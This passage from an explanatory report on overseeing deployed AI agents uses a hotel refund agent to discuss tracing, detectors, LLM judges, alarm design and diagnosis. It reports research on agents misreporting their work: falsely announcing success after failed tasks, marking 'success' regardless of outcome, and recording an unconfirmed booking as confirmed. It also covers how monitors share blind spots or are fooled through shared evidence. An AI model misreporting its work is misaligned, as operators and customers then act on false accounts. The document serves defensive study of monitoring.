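A vendor that wants the messages can use the conventions' separate record for them, which is independent of the main trace (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*). The vendor could presumably give fewer people access to that record. Wang recommends deciding in advance what to remove, where the data may go, how long to keep it and who may read it.

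### An unfinished standard

The conventions are not stable. Wang reports that OpenTelemetry moved them into their own repository in June 2026, with version 1.42.0 of its main conventions, so that it could develop them separately. They were still labelled "Development" in the new repository, which had no official release as of August 21, 2026. OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, the notice at the old address, confirms that the project no longer maintains them there.

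Tools in use may therefore follow different versions. OpenTelemetry asked existing tools not to switch to newer names by default, so that updates wouldn't break anything that relied on the old ones. In *Day 29｜展望*, Fngi (2026), who writes about AI security, warns that when an update renames a detail, a dashboard that filters by the old name can miss part of the data without warning. At the hotel, the monthly count of failed refunds might drop to zero after a software update even though refunds are still failing, and the manager might think the vendor has fixed the problem.

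Adding these records to an agent is also a job for engineers, who must find the right points in the agent's software, match its operations to the conventions, test the result and keep it working as the software changes. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) says this takes substantial time for each new framework. OpenTelemetry has been testing whether AI agents can do much of the work, with engineers reviewing their plans and code. The hotel can't do any of this itself, so the quality of its traces depends on its vendor.

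### Who the displays are for

Products that display traces mostly serve developers. *XAGEN* (Wang, Koh and colleagues, 2025) describes three commercial dashboards, AgentOps, Langfuse and Langtrace, which show traces together with measurements such as time, tokens and error rates. It describes them as powerful but designed mainly for people with substantial technical expertise.

The model vendors have their own consoles. Anthropic's console lists every session with its status, start time and model. It also shows the details of each tool call and a timeline of events, though only developers and administrators can open the timeline. OpenAI's *Observability and usage* explains how to search for a session by its identifier and inspect its turns, tool calls and subagents. Each OpenAI trace covers one turn, or cycle of work, so a guest who writes three times may leave three traces.

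Other products export traces for use in separate tools. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic added an export, in public beta, that lets developers send traces from its platform to the observability tools they already use. Salesforce's *Export Agentforce Session Tracing Data (Beta)* describes a similar export for its business agents. It produces a file in JSON, a text format meant for programs, which the customer loads into another tool.

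The same trace can be clear or confusing depending on the display. According to OpenTelemetry's guide, many platforms show messages as raw JSON, which is hard to read. The guide demonstrates the Aspire Dashboard, a free viewer that shows the same data in something like a chat window, with the user's messages, the agent's replies and each tool's input and result in order. A clerk could probably follow that view, but someone has to install the viewer by typing a command several lines long.

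The ratings in the next table are estimates of which views would help a clerk. They are judgements based on what each view contains, because the products' documentation reports no tests with people like the clerk.

| View | Could a clerk use it? |
|---|---|
| List of sessions | Yes, to find a run by its time, though the status word says little about the outcome |
| Chat-style view | Yes, if the vendor records content |
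| Details of each tool call | Yes, if the tools have plain names and the vendor records inputs and results |
| Tree of spans with durations | With an hour's instruction, mainly to find errors and long waits |
| Charts of tokens and response times | Rarely, except to notice an unusual bill |
| Raw JSON | No |

The clerk may have trouble finding the right session. By default, Anthropic's kit labels events with the identity of the account that calls the model, which at the hotel would be the vendor's. Unless the vendor adds a booking number or a guest's name, the clerk has to search by time, and at a busy hour several guests may have written within the same few minutes.

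The most useful display for a clerk would probably be much shorter than any of these. It could list only the calls that changed something, in ordinary language: "1:12, refund of €140 on booking 4471, no answer from the payment company" and "1:12, refund of €140 on booking 4471, accepted, reference R-2093". The eight-row trace would shrink to two lines, and the clerk would easily notice the possible double payment. A vendor could generate this list automatically if its harness marked each call as reading or changing data, as Anthropic's Office agents do.

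### XAGEN: a display for mixed expertise

Wang, Koh and colleagues set out to build a display that people with little knowledge of AI could use to find and correct failures. They first interviewed 12 people at their organisation who worked with systems of several agents: seven developers, an engineering manager, two research scientists and two domain experts with limited AI expertise.

All 12 participants found the existing tools hard to learn. One estimated that it would take a week to install a system and get started with it. Another had to add commands by hand to make the program print what it was doing, because the logs were incomplete. A third wrote code to pass results from one agent to another, and had to keep going back to work out whether the agent or the code was wrong. Developers and domain experts both complained that they couldn't interrupt a run once it had started. One participant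 sometimes waited ten minutes to check a fix.

Technical knowledge didn't help much with judging the results. Participants lacked reliable measures of quality, and one described relying on search-engine marketing specialists to assess the output by hand. Similarly, the hotel clerk can judge better than the vendor's engineers whether a refund was right, but has no easy way to find the step where the agent went wrong.

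XAGEN draws a flowchart from the logs, with a block for each agent, task and tool. The blocks light up in order as the run proceeds, and the user can replay earlier runs. Users can also attach comments to a block and edit the agents' instructions on the same screen.

The third feature is an LLM judge, a language model that assesses each task's output. It receives the task description, the expected output, any earlier comments from users and the agent's final answer. It outputs a verdict of "yes" (scored 1), "no" (0) or "unsure" (0.5), with a short explanation. The system shows the average score over recent runs as a ring on the flowchart. A half-full ring can therefore mean one "yes" and one "no", or two "unsure" verdicts.

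The judge's instructions don't include the results of tool calls, which is a more serious weakness for the hotel. If the agent wrote "I've refunded your €140" after the payment company had returned an error, the judge couldn't detect the error. This matters less for the jobs XAGEN was designed for, such as producing webpages and written summaries, where the output is the finished product, than for a refund, which has to appear in the ledger.

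The researchers tested XAGEN with eight colleagues whose experience of building AI systems varied widely. Each participant used both XAGEN and raw logs combined with AgentOps, in an order that varied between participants. The two tasks were to improve a system that designed webpages and one that summarised academic literature. The researchers had set up both systems to produce poor results, such as a page without its formatting, and participants had to find the problems and edit the agents' instructions.

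Participants gave XAGEN higher ratings for understanding, usability, helpfulness and satisfaction. They liked the flowchart best and rated the comments feature least useful, partly because 20-minute sessions left too little time to revise the system repeatedly. Several participants valued the judge for pointing them to the agent responsible, and one called its feedback "sometimes even more thorough than my own". Some copied its explanations into their revised instructions.

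These results are participants' opinions. The study didn't measure whether participants found faults faster with XAGEN or whether their corrections worked, though the researchers list both as measures for future tests. The eight participants may also have rated the prototype generously because their own colleagues had built it.

The test also left out the hardest part of the clerk's job, which is noticing that something is wrong. Participants already knew there was a problem and could see it in the output. The clerk may be looking at a failed run in which every block lit up in order and the guest received a polite confirmation. A tidy flowchart could make such a run look more trustworthy than it is, but nobody has tested this.

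### What a trace cannot show

A trace contains the responses that the harness received, even when they are wrong. Yin and colleagues sent agents forged success codes, and a trace would have recorded each one as a successful call. The refund to the expired card would also appear successful, because the bank rejected it after the trace had ended.

An action can also have effects that the harness doesn't log. If the agent cancels a room, the booking system may offer it on travel websites and another guest may book it within minutes, but the trace contains only the cancellation. Traces contain even less detail when an agent runs commands on a computer. With Anthropic's kit, the steps inside a command appear in the trace only if the program it starts produces its own spans, so a short script that changes 50 bookings could appear as a single row.

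A trace also doesn't show whether anybody wanted the action. A refund produces the same spans whether or not the guest was entitled to it. A record of approval helps only a little. If the owner gave standing permission for refunds in March, a refund in November will be recorded as approved even though no one considered that case.

Finally, spans can go missing. If Anthropic's kit can't deliver its telemetry, the agent keeps running and the kit discards the data, by default without showing an error. The kit also sends spans in batches, every five seconds unless a developer changes the interval, and loses any unsent ones if something kills the process. A run that crashes is therefore especially likely to leave an incomplete trace. If the crash comes just after the refund, the trace might end at the booking lookup, and a clerk who assumed it was complete would pay the guest a second time.

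An empty dashboard is ambiguous for the same reason. It can mean that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting, as OpenTelemetry's *When Missing Telemetry Is the Signal* (2026) points out. The hotel can check by comparing the traces with its ledger. If the ledger shows 14 refunds for the night and the traces contain only 11 successful refund calls, either some spans are missing or somebody issued three refunds by other means. The clerk can ask the evening staff whether they issued any. If they didn't, the vendor needs to find out where the records went.

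## Anomalies: finding trouble the agent does not report

Suppose a wedding party cancels, and the hotel's agent correctly issues fourteen refunds in ten minutes. The refunds are an anomaly, a departure from the agent's expected behaviour, but nothing is wrong. Suppose instead that the agent has left the €7 tourist tax out of every refund since March. This is a fault, meaning that something in the agent, its instructions or the services it uses is making its work wrong. A monitor that compares the agent's behaviour with its past behaviour will not detect the fault, because it has happened every night for months.

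An alarm is a signal that a person should act. The clerk would want one for the tax but not for the wedding, so the hotel has to compare the agent's work with a standard of correct work, such as the hotel's price list. Many monitors can only compare it with the agent's past behaviour, which is a poor substitute.

### Four kinds of detector

A fixed rule is a condition that a person writes and a program tests, such as "no refund larger than the deposit". It takes almost no computing power and gives the same answer every time, but it catches only what its author thought of. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026), researchers tested an agent that copies values from technical datasheets. They planted 50 failures by withholding its tools for finding or cross-checking a value. Two rules that checked whether the agent had used those tools found all 50, which was certain because the agent could not use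 tools it did not have. Both rules would have missed an agent that used its tools on the wrong datasheet.

A rule can also track a total over many nights. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is an old method for detecting small, lasting changes, and *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applies it to agents. If three refunds a night is normal, the hotel could add each night's refunds to a running total, subtract four, and reset the total to zero if it falls below zero. With an alarm set to go off when the total exceeds five, nights with 5, 6, 5 and 6 refunds would give totals of 1, 3, 4 and 6. The alarm would go off on the fourth night, although no single night looks strange. The wedding would set off the same alarm immediately.

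A statistical classifier uses past runs with known outcomes to learn which words or tool calls tend to accompany failure, then scores each new run. An LLM judge can apply a policy that nobody has turned into a rule. Finally, the operator can look up the result in the system of record.

| Detector | Fourteen correct refunds | Tax missing from every refund |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Alarm, if a rule limits refunds per hour | Alarm only if someone wrote a rule about the tax |
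| Statistical classifier | Probably an alarm, since few past runs look like this | Silence, unless someone had marked such refunds as wrong |
| LLM judge | Probably silence, if it can read the cancellations | Alarm only if it has the price list and does the sum |
| Look-up | Silence, because every refund matches a cancellation | Alarm only if it compares amounts as well as checking that a refund exists |

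### How often agents announce success after failing

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) is the largest study of false success. Most of its data come from tau2-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company. To decide whether a run succeeded, a program compares the final state of the database with the state the task called for. Advani collected 9,876 published runs by models from eight families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

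Advani sorted the failed runs by searching each agent's closing message for set phrases. A failure counted as a false success if the message contained a phrase such as "successfully" or "has been" and none such as "I cannot" or "shall I proceed". It counted as an honest failure if the message contained only phrases of the second kind, and as ambiguous if it contained both kinds or neither. Human readers agreed with this crude method on 91.5% of a sample of 200.

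| Customers of | Runs | Successes | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 1,404 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Shop | 4,029 | 3,134 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Phone company | 4,050 | 3,608 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 9,876 | 8,146 | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 20% |

There were 616 false successes. GPT-5.2 falsely announced success in 13% of its failures, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking did so in 79%. In its written reasoning, Qwen tended to infer that the action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

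The phone company's 3% may be so low because the simulated customer in that part of the test can also act and see the state of things, and so can immediately contradict a false claim that the phone now works. In the other two parts, only the agent can change the records. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis, since there was only one such setting, with 15 false successes, and its tasks differ in other ways too. If it is right, a hotel could gain a lot by sending each guest a link to the live booking record. Customer checks would help less with refunds, which guests can't see for days.

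Advani's second source was AppWorld, a test of coding agents that handle email, payments and shopping. The agents write "success" or "fail" into a database field, so nobody has to interpret their prose. Two of the four agent designs wrote "success" every time they finished, regardless of the result, so Advani left them out. In the other two, the agents wrote "success" in 1,425 of the 1,879 failures with a stated status (75.8%). The models date from 2024 (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder), so this rate is weak evidence about current ones.

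### Why judges failed and word counts did better

Advani then tested whether LLM judges could pick out the false successes, again using AUROC. If the clerk had one real refund and one imaginary one, a judge with an AUROC of 0.65 would pick out the imaginary one 65% of the time.

Advani tested five models as judges on tau2-bench (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini), each with five sets of instructions, including a checklist and a turn-by-turn review. Sonnet 4.5 had the best score, 0.640, when it could not see the agent's closing message. It scored 0.632 when given the full task specification, which the agent never had.

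The judges seem to have taken confident language as evidence of success. Three of them rated runs with phrases like "has been processed" as more complete than runs with phrases like "I'm unable to", by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, whatever the real outcome. When they had to compare runs that falsely claimed success with runs that admitted failure, they gave lower marks to the runs that admitted failure.

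Much simpler software did better. Advani's classifiers counted words and pairs of words and learned from labelled runs which ones were associated with false success. They scored about 0.83 on tasks absent from their training data. But they had a great advantage over the judges because they were trained on the outcomes of thousands of similar runs.

The wording of the closing message can't be the main explanation for this result, because classifiers that never saw that message did almost as well as those that did (0.924 against 0.934, on an easier version of the test). This check matters because Advani defined false successes by their wording, so a classifier that counts words might just reproduce the definition.

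The AppWorld result, an AUROC of 0.95 from sequences of tool calls, is less useful than it looks because the data contained only failures. The classifier was separating false successes from failures that the agent had already marked "fail", which an operator can do by reading the status field. Operators need to separate false successes from real successes, and only the tau2-bench figure measures how well a classifier does this.

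Classifiers also perform worse in settings they weren't trained on. One trained on the airline and tested on the shop, or the reverse, scored between 0.66 and 0.70. Adding 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new setting raised the simplest classifier's score to 0.83. With 12 failures a month, of which perhaps half are false successes, the hotel would need about a year and a half to collect 100 false successes. Only a vendor that pools cases from many hotels could realistically build such a classifier.

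### Judges that see more

Advani's judges are all older models, so stronger ones might do better. Later studies don't repeat this test, but they suggest that a judge's access to evidence matters more than its strength.

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulated a refund desk with a written procedure and planted one fault in each of 300 otherwise correct runs. Some faults left the reply to the customer unchanged, as when the agent refunded the right amount but skipped the eligibility check. A small model that read only the request and the reply flagged 61% of the faulty runs, but also 33% of the correct ones. It could not detect the faults that left the reply unchanged, and flagged those runs exactly as often as their correct counterparts.

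The same model, given the full record and told to check each step, flagged 86% of the faulty runs and none of the 100 correct ones. It was still poor at checking the reply itself. Mohammadi had added one of four invented promises to some of the replies, and the model always caught one of the four promises but almost never the other three. Running the model three times and taking a majority vote made no measurable difference.

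Advani's judges could also read the whole run, but they still did poorly. The most likely reason is that Mohammadi's runs were about six steps long and broke a written procedure in one place, while a tau2-bench run is a long conversation whose mistake may lie in which record the agent changed. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) falls between the two, with a judge that generally noticed when an agent's tool calls didn't support its claim of success. The study also shows how an unsupported claim can mislead people if nobody notices it. An agent announced a flight booking that it had never confirmed, then put both flights in the user's calendar as "confirmed", so anyone who later looked there would have found apparent support for the claim.

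LLM judges do well when the record shows the result. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) had people label 931 runs by agents operating phone apps. A plain judge that saw up to 48 screenshots per run agreed with the human labels 90.9% of the time, more often than most of the more elaborate designs. This doesn't contradict Advani, because in many of the failed runs the agent had visibly not finished, and the screenshots let the judge see the state of the app as well as the agent's account of it.

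A judge can also inspect the system itself. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave the same models the same runs to judge, with and without tools for inspecting the system. Its main score was F1, out of 100, which penalizes both missed successes and wrongly accepted failures. Access raised GPT-5-mini from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 64.5 to 77.3. The full-size GPT-5 scored 61.0 without access. Making the judges reason for longer didn't reliably help.

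*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker that turns the task into a list of requirements, then reads files, databases and screens to check whether each was met. The checker can use the agent's message to decide where to look, but never as proof. To confirm that a note was saved, for example, it opens the file, because the text on the screen isn't enough. A requirement with too little evidence stays "unknown", and the checker may decline to give a verdict.

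| Where the agents worked | Failed runs that an ordinary judge passed | Failed runs that VeriCUA passed | Runs that VeriCUA left undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone apps | 15.4% | 7.7% | 18% |
| Desktop programs | 27.9% | 13.9% | 22% |
| Scientific software | 24.8% | 5.4% | 30% |

VeriCUA rejected about 80% of the agents' false reports of completion, partly because it left some runs undecided and an undecided run doesn't count as passed. In a harder test on recorded runs, a stronger underlying model raised VeriCUA's accuracy by 2.7 points, while the accuracy of two conventional judges changed by +0.4 and −0.7 points.

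The wording of the judge's question also matters. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), two judges often disagreed when classifying an agent's behaviour (agreement of 0.58, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Their agreement rose to 0.91 when they only had to compare the agent's answer with the known correct one. So "Does the ledger show a €140 refund on this booking?" is a better question for a judge than "Did the agent handle this guest well?"

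### What "done" is worth

An operator can use Advani's counts to calculate how much to trust an agent's report of success. Of 9,876 tau2-bench runs, 8,146 succeeded, so before reading anything, the operator should give a run an 82% chance of having succeeded. The agent also reported success in 616 runs that failed. Assuming it reported every real success, 8,146 of its 8,762 reports of success were true, so a report of success should raise the operator's estimate from 82% to 93%.

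If p is the chance that a task succeeds and f is the share of failures that the agent reports as successes, the chance that a run reported as done succeeded is p / (p + (1 − p)f). For a task that succeeds half the time, Advani's overall f of 0.356 gives a 74% chance, so about one in four runs that the agent reports as done has failed.

| Case | f | Before "done" | After "done" |
|---|---|---|---|
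| All of Advani's tau2-bench runs | 36% | 82% | 93% |
| Airline and shop only | 47% | 78% | 88% |
| A task that succeeds half the time | 36% | 50% | 74% |
| The same, at the airline and shop rate | 47% | 50% | 68% |
| The same, at GPT-5.2's rate | 13% | 50% | 88% |
| The same, at Qwen3-Max-Thinking's rate | 79% | 50% | 56% |
| The hotel, at the airline and shop rate | 47% | 98% | 99% |

The airline and shop rate is probably the better guide for a hotel, because the phone company's 3% lowers the average. If a busy clerk had mistaken all 361 ambiguous failures for successes, the 93% in the top row would be 89%.

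An operator can't use an agent's reports to find failures if the agent always reports success. *Done Is Not Correct*, the study of agents doing computer-aided design, found nearly this pattern in agents that wrote their design in one go. They claimed completion in 98% of attempts, and 64% of those claims were true. About 64% of all attempts succeeded, so a claim of completion gave the operator no further information about whether an attempt had succeeded.

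The researchers then changed the harness so that it did not accept "done" until the agent had seen measurements of its final part. The success rate rose to about 78%, and 96% of the claims were true. Showing the agents the same measurements without that requirement left the figure at 68%, so the improvement came mainly from the requirement. A hotel could ask its vendor for a similar harness that holds back any message about a refund until the agent has read the refund's ledger entry.

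### How many alarms a week

Someone still has to decide which detector scores justify disturbing a person. The hotel's agent handles 20 requests a night, or 140 a week. If 2% fail, that makes 2.8 failures a week, about 1.3 of them false successes at the airline and shop rate. Advani reports how the tau2-bench classifier performed at three settings. We can apply its error rates to the hotel if we assume, generously, that it would work equally well there.

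| Share of runs flagged in Advani's test | Real alarms a week at the hotel | False alarms a week | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7 | 2.1 | 24% |
| 10% | 0.9 | 7.4 | 11% |
| 20% | 1.2 | 20.4 | 5% |

At the middle setting, half the alarms in Advani's own data were real. With the same detector, only one in nine would be real at the hotel, because the hotel's agent fails less often and so good runs outnumber failures by more. Moving from the strictest setting to the loosest would catch one extra false success about every two weeks but add 18 false alarms each week. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* found that the failure rate had the same effect with a different detector, set to flag 10% of good runs. A quarter of its alarms were real when 5% of runs failed, and 6% were real when 1% failed.

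That paper recommends using such scores to rank runs for review, so that a person with time for three checks looks at the three most suspicious runs. For refunds, it is simpler for the hotel to check every request against the ledger. If 30 of the week's 140 requests involve money, the clerk has about four to look up each night, at a minute each. A classifier makes more sense for requests with no ledger to consult, such as questions about policy.

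### What refineries and hospitals learned about alarms

In July 1994 an explosion damaged the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. The British safety regulator found that two operators had faced 275 alarms in the eleven minutes before the explosion. Alarms cost almost nothing to add to a computerised control system, and engineers had added them freely. The industry responded with two documents on managing alarms, the British guide EEMUA 191, first published in 1999, and the American standard ISA-18.2, published in 2009.

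Both base their limits on what one person can handle. As a long-run average, about one alarm every ten minutes is likely to be acceptable, and an operator can manage about two at most. Ten or more in ten minutes is an alarm flood, and operators can't be expected to deal with each one. ISA-18.2 also suggests that about 80% of alarms should have low priority, 15% medium and 5% high, because a priority shared by half the alarms doesn't help an operator choose which to handle first.

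The clerk would get about eight alarms a week at the classifier's middle setting, far below these limits. A vendor watching 200 such hotels from one support desk would get about ten alarms an hour, day and night, which is close to the most one person can manage.

Studies in hospitals show that false alarms do harm even when there are too few to overwhelm people. Barbara Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days in 2013. They counted 187 audible alarms per bed per day, and of the 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms they reviewed, 88.8% were false, almost exactly the same proportion as in the hotel example. In a 2015 study at a children's hospital, Christopher Bonafide and colleagues found that nurses responded more slowly after a run of alarms that had needed no action. It is reasonable to ignore an alarm that is nearly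 always wrong, so the habit is hard to train out of people. A clerk who has checked seven alarms in a row and found that each refund was good will probably not check the eighth very carefully.

The most useful idea from the refineries is their definition of an alarm, which under ISA-18.2 is a signal that requires a timely response from the operator. For each alarm, engineers must record the likely cause, the response, the time available and the consequence of doing nothing. Signals that require no response belong in a log. "Two refunds on booking 4471: check the ledger now" meets this definition because it gives the operator something specific to do, while "unusual activity detected" does not.

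| Signal at the hotel | Priority | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Two refunds on one booking | High | Check the ledger at once and stop further refunds on that booking |
| Guest told of a refund, no ledger entry after ten minutes | Medium | Check the ledger again before the end of the shift |
| Agent's wording resembles past failures | Low | Put the run on the morning's review list |
| More refunds than usual, all matching cancellations | None | Log it |

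One failure can set off many signals. If the payment service goes down at one in the morning, the hotel may get a stall warning, a rise in the error rate and a missing ledger entry for each of five guests. The clerk needs one alarm that names the payment service. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of research and practitioners' writing, lists merging related alerts as an unsolved problem, along with handling repeated alerts and choosing thresholds.

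A refinery's pressure alarm usually leaves operators minutes to open a valve, but an agent's payment may have gone through by the time a monitor reads the agent's message. It is therefore better to check irreversible actions before the agent takes them than to raise an alarm afterward. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tested fixed rules that checked the records just before an agent changed anything and blocked changes that broke policy. On tau2-bench's airline tasks, the rules raised the success rate of GPT-4o mini, a small, older model, from 29.6% to 42.0%, because the agent could often recover after a clear refusal.

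### What an anomaly report should contain

An alarm that reaches the clerk should include enough information to respond without opening a trace. The fields below combine the refineries' requirements with VeriCUA's practice of tying every finding to a specific check. Nobody appears to have tested this list with people like the clerk.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| What should be true | Every refund promised to a guest appears in the payment ledger within ten minutes |
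| What the monitor found | Guest on booking 4502 told of a €90 refund at 2:40; no ledger entry at 2:51 |
| Where the evidence comes from | Payment company's ledger, read by the monitor at 2:51 |
| What is still unknown | Whether the payment company received the request |
| Who is affected | One guest, who expects €90; no other open refunds tonight |
| Whether it is continuing | Agent has finished this task and is answering other guests |
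| How often this alarm is right | 8 of the last 10 |
| What to do, and by when | Check the ledger again at 3:00; do not pay by hand before then |

The field that vendors are most likely to leave out is how often the alarm has been right. With it, the clerk can treat an alarm that is right eight times in ten differently from one that is right once in nine. To calculate this figure, somebody has to record the result of every check, and those records would also help to train a classifier later. The evidence field guards against a report that merely repeats the agent's account, because a tired clerk can mistake "agent states refund issued" for "ledger shows refund".

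The fields describe a symptom and don't identify its cause, which needs other methods.

### Monitors that fail separately from the agent

A checker is useful only if it catches the agent's errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes measuring the share of the agent's actual errors that the checker accepts. If an agent is right 98% of the time, a checker that approves everything is also right 98% of the time, even though it accepts every error.

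Using a second model as the checker gives less protection than it seems to. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested three leading models from different companies as judges. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were unrelated. If two judges each erred in 8% of cases and their errors were unrelated, the second would repeat 8% of the first one's mistakes. At the study's average error correlation of 0.56, it would repeat about 60%.

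Buying the second model from another company may not help much. That study found that judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same one, while *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap within a company. Both studies found that accurate models can still make the same errors, and the older one found that more accurate models share more of them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend, so the problem may get worse as models improve.

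A checker that relies on the same evidence as the agent can be misled by it, even if the two have nothing else in common. When an agent in Mittal and colleagues' study wrote refunds straight into the business's own database, any monitor that read that database would have agreed with the agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an experiment on monitors that approve agents' actions, in which every reliable way of fooling the monitor used a source that both it and the agent relied on. The trace is also a shared source. Yang and colleagues' FaithDetector can find a report that contradicts the trace, but if the payment company's response was wrong, the report and the trace will both contain the same error. *Agent System Operations* (2026) adds that some of the data in an agent's monitoring records may itself come from a language model.

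Language models share blind spots, so a model monitoring an agent can miss the same problems the agent does. Fixed rules have blind spots too, but they are unlikely to be the same ones. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) describes a table-processing system whose monitor uses rules instead of a model for this reason. The monitor warns when a step deletes more than 30% of the rows, a threshold the developers chose because legitimate summaries also delete rows.

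A monitor can also stop working without anyone noticing. The vendor can test it by planting a fault, and the clerk can confirm that the alarm arrives. For example, the vendor might mark a refund as paid on a dummy booking once a month. The hotel can also ask the payment company to email a list of the day's refunds every morning. That list doesn't pass through the agent, its model, its harness or the vendor's servers, so it would arrive even if all four failed.

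## Diagnosis without a specialist

A good anomaly report can show the clerk that a guest's promised refund is missing from the ledger, but not why. For an operator, diagnosis means narrowing a symptom to the smallest part they can change or replace. A mechanic who finds a failed alternator replaces it without asking which winding burned out. Similarly, a clerk who traces the missing refund to the agent's expired login has a complete diagnosis, even if nobody yet knows why the login lapsed. The vendor's engineer may need to investigate further because they can change more of the system.

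### The parts of an agent

An agent has fewer replaceable parts than a car. The hotel's options look roughly like this:

| Part | Possible fault | Evidence that points to it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | A sentence about reassuring guests leads the agent to promise refunds it hasn't requested | The same error on many bookings, starting after an edit | Owner or vendor |
| Stored memory or context | A note about one guest's closed dispute affects another guest's request | The error disappears in a fresh conversation | Clerk, if the product has a "clear" button |
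| Tool or its login | The access key for the payment company has expired | Every refund fails while room changes still work | Owner or vendor |
| Data | The booking lists the wrong rate or an old card | Only this booking goes wrong | Clerk |
| Model version | The vendor switched to a new model on Tuesday | Several unrelated habits change on the same day | Vendor |
| The task itself | The guest paid a travel website, which still holds the money | A person at the desk couldn't do it either | Nobody at the hotel |

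When an agent fails, an operator can easily overlook a defect in the task or wrongly blame the task for the agent's mistake. *Verifying the Verifiers* tested whether models could tell an agent's own failures from defects in the programming tasks it was given. The best judge, which could run code to investigate, came close to human readers (agreement of 0.833, against 0.929 between the humans). Weaker models blamed the task too often. If an agent reports that a request was impossible, the clerk should try it by hand, or at least check the booking, before telling the guest.

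### How machines lead a mechanic to the part

Car and aircraft makers have spent decades helping people repair equipment they didn't design. Much of this help starts with a built-in test, in which the equipment checks itself and reports a pass, a fail or a fault code.

Every new car sold in the United States since the 1996 model year has a standard socket for reading such codes. Code P0301, for example, means cylinder 1 is misfiring. The engine computer measures the crankshaft's speed, which should rise slightly each time a cylinder fires, and stores the code if the rise from cylinder 1 is repeatedly missing. The cause could still be the spark plug, the ignition coil or the fuel injector. On an engine with one coil per cylinder, the mechanic can swap the coils of cylinders 1 and 2. If the code changes to P0302, the fault has moved with the coil and a new coil will fix it, but if P0301 returns,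 the coil is fine.

In an airliner, one dead sensor can make several systems report errors at once. The Boeing 747-400, which entered service in 1989, has a central maintenance computer that groups reports that probably share a cause and displays a single message for them. The mechanic looks up that message in a fault-isolation manual, a decision tree in which each test result leads to another test or to an instruction to replace a particular box. A mechanic can exchange this box, which airlines call a line-replaceable unit, at the gate, and a workshop repairs it later.

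The mechanic can do all of this without understanding the electronics inside the box. It works because designers divided the machine into units with known inputs and outputs, so a test at the boundary between two units rules out a fault on one side or the other. An agent has a few boundaries like this, though none inside the model. For example, the trace can show exactly what the harness sent to the payment company and what came back, which is usually enough to tell a bad request from a bad response.

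### No fault found

Repair workshops often find that a unit sent in as faulty passes every test. They record this result as "no fault found". Published estimates of its frequency in aircraft electronics commonly range from about 20% to 50% of the units removed. In 1999, Kimseng and colleagues reported that 96% of the cruise-control modules that customers had returned to a car maker passed its bench tests, which did not reproduce conditions in a car.

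Intermittent faults are a major cause. A cracked solder joint may lose contact only when the box is cold and vibrating, and work on a warm, still bench. The workshop puts the box back on the shelf, and another aircraft gets it. Mechanics in a hurry also replace several boxes at once, most of which are healthy. Sometimes the fault is in the wiring between the boxes. Sometimes nothing is broken. Accenture estimated in 2008 that 68% of the electronics American consumers returned worked properly but had not met their buyers' expectations, while only 5% were defective.

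Built-in tests also raise false alarms. In its report for 2014, the Pentagon's testing office found that the F-35 fighter's diagnostics raised more than one false alarm per flight hour, when the requirement allowed no more than one in fifty hours.

Agents also have a no-fault-found problem. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave a programming agent 150 tasks, eight times each, without changing anything between attempts. It solved 77 tasks every time, 45 some of the time and 28 never. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) retried 124 failures by agents doing simulated office work and kept only the 78 where the agent failed at least two of three attempts. The other 46 are roughly what a workshop would send back marked "no fault found".

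A vendor who repeats a failed case once and sees it work has learned very little. If a fault appears in a share q of runs, the chance that n repeats all go well is (1 − q)ⁿ. A fault that appears in one run in five has a 51% chance of not appearing in three repeats. To have a 95% chance of seeing it, the vendor would need 14 repeats, or 149 if the fault appears in one run in fifty.

### Asking a model to find the mistake

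Researchers have tried to automate diagnosis by giving a model the trace of a failed run and asking it where the run went wrong. They call this failure attribution. The usual definition of the task comes from Who&When, a 2025 collection of 184 failed runs from systems in which several agents work together. A method has to identify the responsible agent and the decisive step, meaning the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed.

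*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) compares its method, EMFA, with random choice and earlier approaches. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) and *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) test newer methods on the same runs. Some of these papers report results separately for the collection's two parts, so the table combines them, weighted by size.

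| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 24% | 14% |
| GPT-4o, shown the whole trace | 56% | 13% |
| Three 2026 models, shown the whole trace | 62–63% | 15–18% |
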